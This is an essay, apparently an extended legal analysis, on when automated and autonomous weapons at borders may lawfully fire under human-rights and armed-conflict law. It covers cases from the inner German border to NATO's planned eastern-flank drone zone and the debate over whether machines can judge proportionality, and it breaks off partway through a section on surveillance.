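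In peacetime, the crew of a mast fitted with a thermal camera and a gun may shoot a man approaching the border only if he threatens someone's life and less force would not stop him. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for one of a few purposes, such as defending a person from violence or making a lawful arrest. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005) that police may not shoot a fugitive who threatens nobody, even if he would otherwise escape.

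In a war between two states, the same crew may shoot the man without warning if he is an enemy soldier who hasn't surrendered and isn't incapacitated by wounds, even if he isn't threatening anyone at that moment. If he is a smuggler or a refugee, he is a civilian, and the crew may not attack him unless he takes a direct part in the fighting. The police rules still apply to his arrest, because smuggling cigarettes near a war does not make the smuggling part of it.

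The crew therefore needs to know in peacetime how the man is behaving, and in wartime who he is. A tower that labels him "human" provides neither piece of information. Software can recognise a tank more reliably, and a tank is a legitimate target in wartime, so the two legal regimes differ most on the objects that machines identify best.

### Who decides that the law has changed

Whether an armed conflict exists depends mainly on the facts, so a government cannot create one with a gang merely by announcing it. In *Tadić* (1995), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to force against each other. It also held that a conflict between a government and an armed group requires "protracted armed violence" and some organisation on the group's side.

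The government decides which law applies and passes its view to the troops as rules of engagement. No outside body rules on the question at the time, though a court may disagree years later. With an automated system, somebody also has to turn the government's view into settings that specify which targets the system may attack, in which area, and whether a person must approve each shot. The defenders may lose ground if the settings change from policing to armed conflict rules too late, and a premature change may lead the system to kill people whom police should have arrested.

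The threshold for an armed conflict between states is low, and a firefight between two patrols may meet it. A drone that strays across a border because of jamming probably does not, since the state that launched it did not intend to use force against its neighbour. An incursion can violate a country's airspace without starting an armed conflict, and the UN Charter separately governs whether a state may strike back in self-defence. In an emergency, European governments can suspend some of their duties under the European Convention on Human Rights, but Article 15 allows an exception to the right to life only for "deaths resulting from lawful acts of war".

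### The self-firing devices on the inner German border

East Germany built one of the first automated borders. From about 1970 it mounted tens of thousands of SM-70 devices on the fence facing West Germany. Each was a cone packed with explosive and steel fragments that went off without an operator when someone disturbed its tripwire. Guards elsewhere on the border relied on buried mines. The government had removed the SM-70s by the end of 1984.

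After reunification, German courts convicted three senior East German leaders, Fritz Streletz, Heinz Kessler and Egon Krenz, for their part in the killings at the border and sentenced them to between five and a half and seven and a half years in prison. The three argued before the European Court of Human Rights that East German law had permitted the killings, so their convictions broke the rule against retroactive criminal law. The court unanimously rejected this argument in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* on 22 March 2001.

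The court began with East Germany's own statutes, which allowed firearms only for serious crimes and required guards to spare life where possible. East Germany's leaders had overridden those statutes with orders to protect the border at all costs, and the court held that people who had created such a practice could not use it as a defence. East Germany had also ratified the main UN human rights treaty, which protects the right to life. The court singled out mines and automatic-fire systems for their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", and it found that none of the exceptions in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights covered the deaths.

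The judgment is about retroactive punishment, so it isn't a general ban on automated guns at borders. The facts were also extreme, since the state was killing its own citizens for trying to leave. Better target recognition would not have made the fugitives dangerous, even though a manufacturer could argue that a modern sentry gun is far less indiscriminate than a tripwire because it can ignore deer and recognise a guard's uniform. The three men's fence stood on the front line between two nuclear-armed alliances, but this did not help them because no war was under way there.

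### Sentry guns in Korea

South Korea developed armed sentries for the demilitarised zone, the four-kilometre-wide strip between the two Koreas. Samsung's SGR-A1, which the army tested there in 2010, combined cameras, a machine gun and a loudspeaker for demanding a password. Accounts differ on whether it could fire by itself. Early descriptions included an automatic firing mode, but a company spokesman told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* in 2010 that it could not. Engineers at DoDAAM, which makes a similar turret, told the BBC in 2015 that their first version could fire automatically and that customers had asked for safeguards.

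The legal status of the Korean Demilitarized Zone is complicated, even though it looks like the easiest place to automate a gun because the 1953 armistice bars anyone from entering without permission. The rules on attacks depend on actual hostilities, and large-scale fighting ended more than 70 years ago, though the two sides never signed a peace treaty and people often describe them as technically at war. The better view is therefore that police rules apply to a lone figure at the fence on an ordinary night. A real exchange of fire between the armies could change that within minutes.

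Some people who cross the zone are civilians. In November 2020 a former gymnast from the North climbed the fence to seek asylum. The fence's sensors failed to sound an alarm, and soldiers took about 14 hours to find him. On 1 January 2022 he climbed back into the North. This time an alarm sounded, but the soldiers who checked the fence saw nothing wrong. A gun that fired at every human shape would have killed a civilian, which neither body of law permits.

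### The Gaza barrier

Israel and UN investigators disagreed about how much force policing rules allow at the Gaza fence during an ongoing conflict. During the mass demonstrations there in 2018, Israeli soldiers killed 189 Palestinians, 183 of them with live ammunition, according to a UN commission of inquiry. The commission treated the demonstrations as civilian and applied policing rules, which allow potentially lethal fire only against an imminent threat to life.

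Israel told its Supreme Court that the demonstrations were part of its conflict with Hamas, which it said was using the crowds as cover. It accepted that soldiers facing a crowd should follow a form of police rules, but argued that those rules allowed them to shoot "main inciters" in the legs as a last resort. The court accepted that position in May 2018. Deciding which body of law applies may therefore settle less than it seems to, because a government can call its rules "policing" while loosening the conditions for firing.

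By the end of 2021 Israel had completed a new 65-kilometre barrier with radar, cameras, underground sensors and machine guns that soldiers fired from control rooms. On 7 October 2023 the legal question was straightforward. Fighters were attacking in force during an existing conflict, so the gun crews could lawfully have fired on them. But Hamas had prepared for the guns and used small drones to drop explosives on cameras, communications masts and gun positions. It then broke through the fence in dozens of places. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages.

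Before the October 2023 attack, Israel had reduced its troops at the border partly because it trusted the barrier, and soldiers monitoring the screens had reported that Hamas was training for an assault. More automatic firing would not have saved guns that had lost their cameras and communication links, although weapons that could work without a link might have held out longer. That is an argument for autonomy in wartime, but it does not justify letting the same guns fire on demonstrators.

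### Soldiers and drones on the US southern border

The United States has soldiers, surveillance and anti-drone weapons on its border with Mexico, but no fighting there. Joint Task Force-Southern Border, which began work in March 2025, gives border agencies what the military calls "non-law enforcement assistance", including drone detection, intelligence analysis and help with barriers (Vincent, 2026, *Cartel drone ops on the U.S.-Mexico border ‘get more creative every day’*). The phrase matters because the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids soldiers to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it.

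National defense areas partly avoid that limit. In April 2025 the government transferred a strip of border land in New Mexico to the Army and began treating it as part of a base. It has since done the same elsewhere along the border. On this land, troops have the same power to apprehend people as on any military installation (Vincent, 2026, *Task force says drone threats on US-Mexico border increasingly linked to human*). In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge dismissed military trespass charges against nearly 100 migrants because prosecutors had not shown that the migrants knew they were entering a restricted area.

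A national defense area changes who may make an arrest, but not when deadly force is lawful. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if they have good reason to think him dangerous, and entering Army land does not in itself make a migrant dangerous.

In October 2025, the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. It used that claim to justify killing people on suspected smuggling boats. If the claim applied at the border, soldiers there could attack people because they belong to those cartels. Officials on the task force already speak of "narco-terrorists".

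The task force's own figures give little support for treating the border as a battlefield. Vincent reports that it detected at least 378 drones between 22 August and 22 September 2026, turned back 75, engaged 15 and captured one. Its commander, Major General Curtis Taylor, said that 95 to 98 percent of the drone activity was reconnaissance for human trafficking and that the task force had seen no lethal drones. He also pointed to cartels' growing use of lethal drones inside Mexico. That is a good reason to have jammers and lasers ready, but scouting for smugglers doesn't amount to protracted armed violence.

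In October 2026 the departments of defence, transportation and homeland security barred unauthorised drones from the southern border, and Hegseth vowed to shoot down those flown by cartels, according to *Departments of Defense, Transportation, and Homeland Security Announce Southern Border Drone Ban* (Nagle, 2026). The ban simplifies detection because any unauthorised drone is now suspect, but it also puts a rancher's camera drone in the same class as a smuggler's. Neither carries people, so the main danger in bringing one down is to people below and to other aircraft. The Border Patrol's proposed responder drones would give crews more aircraft to tell apart.

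### NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative

NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative would go much further in linking sensors to weapons than the systems at any of these borders. It would connect sensors, drones and long-range weapons along about 3,500 kilometres of frontier from Finland to Romania. Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, the US Army planner who led its development, described it to Manea (2026) in *CSDS-SWJ STRATEGY DEBRIEFS • 12/2026*. Much of the area would be an "uncrewed zone" in three layers. Air and ground sensors would find Russian forces in the first. Attack drones would disrupt them in the second, and artillery, missiles and longer-range drones would destroy what remained in the third.

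A shared network, which the planners call a data backbone, would join the national systems. Each country would keep its data on its own servers, but one country could detect a threat for another to attack. Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's Allied Land Command said sensors would "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries" (*NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone*, Defense News, 2026). *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaked documents call the result a "Kill Web", in which another node takes over when one drops out. The Gaza barrier had no such backup when Hamas struck its towers.

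Most of this doesn't exist yet. *NATO Prepares High-Tech “No-Man’s Zone” on Its Eastern Border to Deter Russia* (Khomenko), an early public account of the plan, gave the end of 2027 as the target for completing it. The initiative is now working towards a smaller goal for that year, an initial capability against drones, according to Adamowski (2026) in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*. Latvia, one of eight countries in the first group, hosted trials in October to test whether different suppliers' equipment could work together, according to Teige (2026) in *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*. Money is less of a problem than it was. In a July statement, NATO (2026) put planned spending on counter-drone capabilities at more than $40 billion over five years.

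### Why the frontline states want it

The planners mainly fear that Russia could seize a piece of territory before the allies agreed on a response, then use nuclear threats to keep it. Rosenberg estimates that Russia assembled 150,000 to 190,000 soldiers on Ukraine's borders before the 2022 invasion, and he expects it to be able to threaten NATO within about two years of a ceasefire. NATO used to rely on the threat of punishing an attacker afterwards. The war in Ukraine has shown how hard it is to win ground back, so the frontline states want to stop an invasion at the border.

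They have few soldiers to do this with. Rosenberg told Manea that NATO can replace drones and sensors but that "it is very difficult to replace a NATO soldier". Machines would wear down the first wave and leave the soldiers for tasks that machines still do badly, such as taking ground. In Latvia, Major Eduards Šinkūns said his brigade was training daily to hold such a zone with unmanned systems, backed by infantry and artillery. Brigadier General Jamie Murray of the Estonian Division worries that Putin might gamble on "nibbling a bit of any of our countries".

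This case is strongest for the scenario the planners have in mind, in which an armoured column crosses the border in force. That would start an armed conflict, and the column's vehicles would be lawful targets. They would be easier to tell from civilian traffic than in a city, at least if residents had left. A system that made such an attack unlikely to succeed might also save more lives than any rule about how the system is used.

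### What the zone may do in peacetime

However, the sensors would run every day, and on nearly all of those days there would be no invasion. The table applies the legal rules to five things the sensors might detect.

| What enters | In peacetime | In an armed conflict with Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone | Track it; jam it or shoot it down if national law allows and the risk below is acceptable | Attack it if it belongs to enemy forces |
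| Balloon carrying cigarettes | Customs matter; bring it down if it endangers aircraft | Customs matter, unless it serves enemy forces |
| Migrant or smuggler on foot | Alert border guards; no lethal force unless the person threatens life | No attack unless the person takes a direct part in the fighting |
| Armed men without insignia | Try to arrest them; lethal force against an imminent threat to life | Attack them if they belong to enemy forces or take a direct part in the fighting |
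| Armoured column | Its entry in force would start a conflict | Attack it, within the limits on civilian harm |

Drones are the most urgent case. Nearly 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, and allied forces intercepted some of them, according to *NATO launches 'Eastern Sentry' to protect eastern EU border* (Schultz, 2025). The Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* later reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had hit a house in the village of Wyryki. By September 2026, NATO was revising its air defence plans in response to incursions by Russian drones and missiles, according to *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (Altman, 2026).

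Gent's examples of the peacetime problem were whether to shoot a drone down and where it might land. The right to life protects people the debris could hit, though not the drone itself. The U.S. Army's *Eyes on the Horizon* notes worries about unexploded ordnance from stray drones in three parts of southern Moldova. Intruding drones aren't always Russian, and a system that treated every drone from the east as a Russian attack would have misidentified the Ukrainian drone that struck an empty fuel depot in the Baltic region in the spring of 2026. A top-level resignation in Latvia followed that strike.

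Smugglers tested these rules in the autumn of 2025, when balloons carrying contraband cigarettes from Belarus repeatedly closed Vilnius airport and Lithuania shut its border crossings with Belarus for several weeks. The danger to airliners can justify bringing the balloons down. The people waiting to collect the cigarettes were criminals, and soldiers had no more right to shoot them than to shoot any other smuggler.

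Migrants pose the harder problem because they cross where the sensors will be. Since 2021 Belarus has steered thousands of people from the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere towards Poland, Lithuania and Latvia, which call this a hybrid attack. In 2024 a man on the Belarusian side fatally stabbed a Polish soldier through the border fence. A guard under such an attack may defend himself. But "hybrid attack" describes the Belarusian government's conduct, and it does not make the migrants combatants. All three countries belong to the European Convention, so *Streletz* is a warning to any government that links a weapon to those sensors before a war.

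No NATO official has suggested attacking migrants, and all the public descriptions concern Russian forces. The simplest safeguard would be to send peacetime detections of people only to border guards and keep that feed away from the weapons. Published accounts of the backbone don't mention such a separation.

### When the zone may move east

The concept, as published by the advocacy group MDAA in *Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*, describes an uncrewed zone that commanders can expand "to the east ahead of crisis as authorities change". This may mean only that machines would move up to the border as tension rises. If it meant crossing the border, armed drones would enter Russia or Belarus before anyone had attacked NATO. That would itself be a use of force and could start the conflict NATO wants to deter. *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line*, a US Army article (Blanco, 2026), similarly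 describes disrupting an adversary's decisions "before large-scale combat begins", though visible preparations could do that without anyone firing.

Murray told Defense News that the kill zone could conceivably be on the Russian side. He was describing a response after deterrence had failed, when a state under attack may lawfully strike military targets on the aggressor's territory. The legal risk lies in the hours before an attack, when commanders must decide whether a build-up is another exercise. Russia massed its forces in 2022 under cover of exercises.

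### Whose permission, and whose law

Allied governments also disagree about what a machine may trigger. Gent said that differing national permissions for letting autonomous sensors fire effectors remain a hurdle. Rosenberg lists "autonomy authorities" among the gaps, though he considers them solvable. In *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (Watkins, 2026), the British exchange officer Major Ben Johnston complained that technical standards differ between nations. Engineers can fix incompatible data formats, but each country's parliament must decide when its soldiers may kill.

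Suppose a Latvian microphone detects a drone heading for Lithuania, where a German crew has the nearest interceptor. Latvia might let its sensor launch an interceptor directly, while Germany might require an officer to approve each launch. If the network applied the loosest rule, Germany would lose control over its own weapon. If it applied the strictest, the drone might arrive before an officer approved the launch. MDAA puts the time from detection to strike along the eastern flank at as little as three to five minutes. The most defensible design would let the country that owns the weapon set the conditions for firing it. Allies could agree in advance on looser conditions for unmanned aircraft over empty land than for anything that might carry people.

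That country would also have the clearest legal duties. In *Andreou v. Turkey* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for shots its forces fired across the ceasefire line in Cyprus at a woman standing outside Turkish-controlled territory. A state that fires across a border can therefore still be bound by the Convention. The state where the shot lands must also protect people on its own territory, so it should know what it has allowed its neighbours to do there. The sensor owner's legal position is less certain, especially if it only passed on a location that someone else misread.

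Officials have responded to worries about the zone by promising that people will make the decisions, but their promises differ slightly. General Thomas Lowin, a senior NATO officer, said that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility", according to SpaceWar. Khomenko reports the same interview as a promise of human control. Responsibility is the weaker promise, because someone can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. Major Ben Schiff, who manages the data backbone, said that people decide what a drone does but don't need to fly it, because "we don't have a million pilots". TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, which quotes him, adds that a person will have the final say on each strike.

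Even the strongest of these promises does not specify which law applies. An officer who approves a target under wartime rules when there is no war breaks the law, even though the decision was under human control. The officer needs to see on the screen which rules are in force, who put them in force, and whether the object is a vehicle, a drone or a person.

### Mines and the withdrawals from the ban

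Several of the same states have also returned to anti-personnel mines, a much older automatic weapon. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans these mines, which it defines as designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The SM-70, with its tripwire, would probably have met that definition. A charge that a soldier sets off by remote control after looking at a camera does not. The treaty therefore allows an armed network that an operator must trigger, but connecting a munition on the ground directly to a sensor that detects people could create a banned mine, however advanced the software.

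Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine-ban treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Their governments argued that Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. They also argued that small armies with long borders cannot give up a cheap weapon that slows infantry. The argument has some merit, since minefields helped to stall Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023 and mines don't need a radio link that an enemy could jam.

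Mines stay active after the reason for laying them has gone. The *Landmine Monitor* counted 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2023, and civilians made up 84 percent of those whose status was known. A commander can switch an armed sensor network to a peacetime setting, call off a strike or exempt a road that refugees are using, none of which is possible with a conventional mine. In that respect the network is the better weapon, provided that its operators can still reach it and do use those controls.

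The five countries that left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, still have other obligations. Amended Protocol II to the CCW requires them to fence, mark and monitor areas that contain long-lived anti-personnel mines, and the European Convention protects anyone who walks into such an area in peacetime. Allies that remain in the Ottawa Convention, such as Germany, which is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, may not assist anyone in laying anti-personnel mines. German soldiers may share a sensor feed with a Lithuanian unit, but they may not use it to help that unit plan a minefield.

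## Proportionality in attack and in surveillance

Armies, police forces and surveillance agencies must all act proportionately, but they compare different things. A commander planning an attack compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage, and enemy soldiers' lives don't count in that comparison. The attack can be lawful even if the commander expects it to kill some civilians. A police officer must count everyone's life, including the suspect's, and may use lethal force only against a threat to life. An agency that watches people must show that its reasons justify the intrusion into their private lives.

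### The rule on attacks

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I (ICRC, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*) forbids an attack if the attacker should expect "incidental loss of civilian life, injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects" that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States never joined the treaty, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found in the ICRC's study of customary law that the same rule binds every party to any armed conflict.

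The rule concerns the harm an attacker *expected*, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a breach. On 17 March 2017 an American air strike hit two snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reported that the officer who approved the strike did not know they were inside, and the investigator concluded that he would have refused if he had known. But bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the information available before the strike was conflicting about the risk to civilians. The harder legal question is whether the officer had done enough to find out who was there.

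The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which rules out vague hopes such as breaking the enemy's morale. Britain and several other states declared on joining the treaty that they would judge the advantage by the attack as a whole. Under that reading, a strike by one drone in a swarm of 40 might look excessive alone but acceptable as part of the operation.

"Excessive" has no agreed definition. Before deploying to Iraq in 2007, Wright attended a course for US Army lawyers and asked a panel that included an Israeli military lawyer, an ICRC adviser and an American scholar whether there was any consensus. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was "unreasonable". The International Criminal Court can convict only when the harm was "clearly" excessive, so an attack can break the proportionality rule without being a crime.

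Article 57 also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The ICRC treats precautions and proportionality as separate conditions. Even a strike expected to kill one civilian for a large military advantage can therefore be unlawful if waiting ten minutes would have spared that person without any military disadvantage.

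### What software can calculate

Militaries already use software to estimate civilian casualties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method in detail. The Pentagon has since replaced that edition, but an August training syllabus (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) still lists the same kinds of worksheets and tables.

An analyst starts by drawing a circle around the target. Its radius combines the reach of the warhead's effects with the likely error in hitting the target. If the circle contains no civilian buildings or gathering places, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. In the early stages of the method, a "low" estimate still allows a risk of just under 10 percent that someone standing in the open at the edge of the circle will be seriously wounded.

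If the circle does contain a civilian building, the analyst looks for a less harmful way to attack, such as a fuse that detonates the bomb underground, and draws a smaller circle. If that still isn't enough, the analyst estimates the casualties:

expected casualties = floor area × share affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending on the weapon, the fuse and the building's position in the circle. Suppose the weapon affects a quarter of a 1,500-square-foot building, or 375 square feet. If the reference table gives eight people per 1,000 square feet, about three people are in that part of the building. The estimate is then three casualties with a factor of 1, or 0.75 with a factor of 0.25.

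The result depends heavily on the population figure. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. AI could produce much better figures by counting people in live video or estimating crowds from phone data. It could also help account for passers-by, whom the 2015 method leaves out unless analysts can predict their presence. The method also excludes weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions such as the one in Mosul.

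Even a perfect casualty estimate would not settle whether an attack was proportionate. Suppose an army knows that destroying a fuel truck will kill three civilians. The military advantage depends on whether the enemy's tanks need that fuel tonight, whether they have another supply and what they would do with the fuel. Software might estimate that the strike would delay the tanks by six hours. Someone would still have to decide how many civilian deaths that delay could justify, and the treaty provides no formula for doing so.

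*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a team planning to disable an air-defence network without firing on it, at the risk of cutting civilian internet cables, and produces a running proportionality score. But the simulation makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority the team gives the AI, so the score can fall even if disabling the air defences would be just as useful.

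Using software is easier to justify when two options offer the same advantage, because the commander then needs to compare only the expected harm. Article 57 already calls for that comparison.

### Casualty limits

For years the US military also set a non-combatant casualty cutoff value for commanders. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes it as the number of civilian casualties an operation can cause before it needs senior approval. With a cutoff of five, a commander could approve a strike expected to kill three civilians but needed a superior's approval for one expected to kill seven.

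Officially, the cutoff determined who made the decision, not whether a strike was lawful. Killing two civilians to destroy an empty truck could be excessive even with a cutoff of five, and a strike above the cutoff could be lawful if the military advantage was great enough.

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, traces the idea to the first night of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. He told Defense Daily that a drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, with four people around him. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four were bodyguards rather than civilians. Gersten said commanders later wanted a limit on civilian deaths that they could cite in such disputes. If the limit was six and only four people were present, they could fire.

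The limits varied with the target and the war. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and zero for most targets during much of Barack Obama's presidency. Gersten said that the limit would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. Limits reported in Gaza have been far higher for comparable targets.

Critics object that a fixed limit replaces judgement. A commander may treat any strike below the limit as already approved, and requests to exceed it can become routine. Gersten recalled that General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, approved such requests "100 times out of 100". A coalition strike at Hatra in Iraq killed civilians although the limit was zero, and BuzzFeed News reported that the strike had violated that limit.

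Some of the best arguments for limits come from people who work to protect civilians. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that lower limits led to less civilian harm because they sent a clear message from the top. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said the limits forced commanders to discuss what harm was acceptable. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, replied that a limit of zero was much stricter than the law required and prolonged the war, which gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

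The Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said the cutoff had been neither effective nor useful. CICDE (2014), France's joint doctrine centre, had already described its own estimation method as a "decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework". A limit is most defensible when it restricts what a junior commander may approve without removing the duty to weigh each strike. If programmers made the same number a weapon's condition for firing, no person would judge whether the target was worth even one life.

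Estimates and limits also need checking against results. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA told Defense Daily that predicted and actual harm differed, and Garlasco said that in more than 20 years he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile the two. It now has fewer people to do so. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now named, reported that its civilian-protection centre had nine staff by the end of fiscal 2025. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, found that the department had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant can't correct an estimate if nobody recorded the actual deaths.

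### Three bystanders and a doubtful target

Suppose a drone operator finds a man who appears to command a rocket crew. Three civilians are standing near him, and each has a 40 percent chance of dying in a strike. The expected number of civilian deaths is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

With an average of 1.2 deaths, the actual number could be anywhere from zero to three. If the three risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is 0.6³, or about 22 percent, and the chance that all three die is about 6 percent. If the three people are standing close together, they may all live or all die. In that case the average is still 1.2, but the chance of three deaths is 40 percent. A commander should see both the average and the chance of three deaths, as well as the likely injuries and damage, which also count under the law.

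Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the man is a civilian. The estimate of expected incidental deaths should stay at 1.2 rather than rise to 1.3, because he is the person under attack and his death would not be incidental. Doubt about his identity falls under distinction, the rule that requires a lawful target. The ICRC lists that requirement separately from the limit on incidental harm, and an attack must satisfy both.

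Adding the 10 percent chance that the man is a civilian to the expected deaths would also give the commander little reason to check who he is, because an advantage large enough to justify 1.2 deaths will nearly always justify 1.3. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Neither article sets a percentage. Britain says the presumption applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and lawyers could disagree about whether 10 percent qualifies. But if another camera angle could settle who the man is, the operator must normally wait for it.

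The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2015 that most incidents of collateral damage resulted from misidentification. The casualty formula assumes that the target has been correctly identified, so it doesn't account for civilians killed because of this mistake.

### Forty minutes later

Suppose the operator has now confirmed who the man is. He is under a bridge, so the army launches a loitering munition to wait until he comes out. At launch, his crew is preparing to fire rockets at a town, and the commander judges that stopping the attack justifies 1.2 expected civilian deaths. The munition then circles for 40 minutes. The table uses a constant 40 percent risk for each bystander.

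| Minutes after launch | Civilians nearby | Expected civilian deaths | Military advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.2 | Large: his death would probably stop the attack |
| 15 | 11, after a minibus stops | 4.4 | Large |
| 30 | 3, after the minibus leaves | 1.2 | Smaller: the crew has fired its rockets |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | Smaller, but he is still a combatant |

The strike might be proportionate at launch, excessive after 15 minutes, doubtful after 30 and lawful again after 40. A camera that counts people could stop the drone from attacking while the minibus was there. It would not detect that the rockets had gone, because that happened somewhere else. The commander might know, but could send that information to the drone only if its radio link still worked.

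The original count also becomes less reliable with every minute. If new people arrive at random, once every 20 minutes on average, the chance that nobody has arrived after *t* minutes is *e*^(−*t*/20), or 78 percent after five minutes and 14 percent after 40. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call such estimates "perishable". According to Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, attackers are not allowed to rely only on earlier estimates.

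A commander who expects jamming to cut the link to a weapon should account for it before launch, by shortening the flight or choosing a place where few people are likely to appear. A government could argue that the duty to cancel never arises once the link is cut, because nothing "becomes apparent" to anyone, but under that reading armies would benefit from losing contact with their weapons.

### Whether a machine may judge proportionality

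Many opponents of autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot lawfully make this judgement. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An attacker must judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.
2. This means weighing lives against military advantage in context, which no formula can do.
3. A machine cannot weigh them, because it only calculates.
4. When an autonomous weapon strikes, no person has made the judgement.
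5. An autonomous strike that endangers civilians is therefore unlawful.

The treaty plainly requires someone to judge proportionality, but lawyers disagree about whether that must be a person. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, reads Article 57 as requiring humans to plan and decide attacks. Some military lawyers argue that the article requires an analysis, which a machine might one day complete as well as a person. The phrase "those who plan or decide" fits the first reading better, since the drafters in 1977 were writing duties for people.

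The claim about formulas is also strong, although Wright's panel shows that experts don't share a standard either. Their disagreement makes it equally hard to program the right answer and to prove that a machine got it wrong.

The weakest premise is that machines only calculate. *Warfare* (2026) makes a version of this claim when it argues that nobody could use such a weapon unless the weapon understood context well enough to tell appropriate from inappropriate targets. Language models can now discuss context fluently, so an argument that depends on their limits may not last. Still, passing a test would not show that a model can judge proportionality. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* uses the American casualty cutoff to set its thresholds for acceptable harm, and a model could stay below a threshold without weighing anything. A better objection is that the value of an attack depends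 on what the commander is trying to achieve, and a small munition cut off from headquarters may not receive word that the plan has changed.

Defenders of autonomous weapons mostly dispute the fourth premise. They say the commander makes the judgement before launch and then limits where the weapon may go, how long it may search and what it may hit. This is a good reply when conditions are stable. If a munition searches for warship radars over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, the commander can foresee every likely strike and judge them all together. The ICRC's objection that the user cannot know exactly what the weapon will hit is true here but not decisive, because the legal test is based on expected harm and does not require certainty.

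The reply is much weaker if the same munition searches a city for six hours. One radar might stand in a field and another on the roof of a block of flats, and no single judgement covers both. Yet the commander's judgement has to hold for every strike that the limits foreseeably allow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. Nobody can then cancel the strike, and civilians depend entirely on the limits set before launch. The argument therefore holds against long searches in places where civilians come and go, but not against every autonomous weapon.

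### Whether precision reduces civilian harm

Supporters also argue that more precise weapons kill fewer civilians, so restricting them would lead to more civilian deaths. This is often true for a single strike on the right target. Halving the radius of the dangerous area reduces its size to a quarter, and expected casualties fall by the same proportion if people are spread evenly around the target. Article 57 may require a commander to use the more precise weapon if it is available and would be effective.

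Precision does not protect a civilian who is mistaken for a target. Armies may also strike more often if strikes become cheaper and faster. If an army halves the civilian deaths per strike but carries out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 50 percent. Each strike could still be proportionate, and the law sets no limit on the total for a whole war.

There is little evidence from real campaigns. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines the early use in Somalia of Project Maven, the American programme that applied AI to drone video. It found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it, so the claim that such AI reduces civilian harm still needs proof. The finding does not show that the software caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year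 Maven began, and strikes became more frequent.

Protecting civilians would be harder in a larger war. According to Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, the scale and pace of such a conflict, and enemy attacks on information systems, would affect how well American forces could protect them. Armies most want autonomy under these conditions.

### When a state may watch

European judges assess the proportionality of surveillance in a more structured way than anyone assesses that of attacks. The leading case on facial recognition is the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Moscow police found pictures on Telegram of a man demonstrating alone in the underground. They identified him within two days, apparently with facial recognition, and arrested him in the underground several days later, apparently with the help of live facial recognition cameras.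 His offence was failing to notify the authorities of his protest. The Russian government did not deny using the technology.

The court first found that the police had interfered with his private life, then applied the usual tests:

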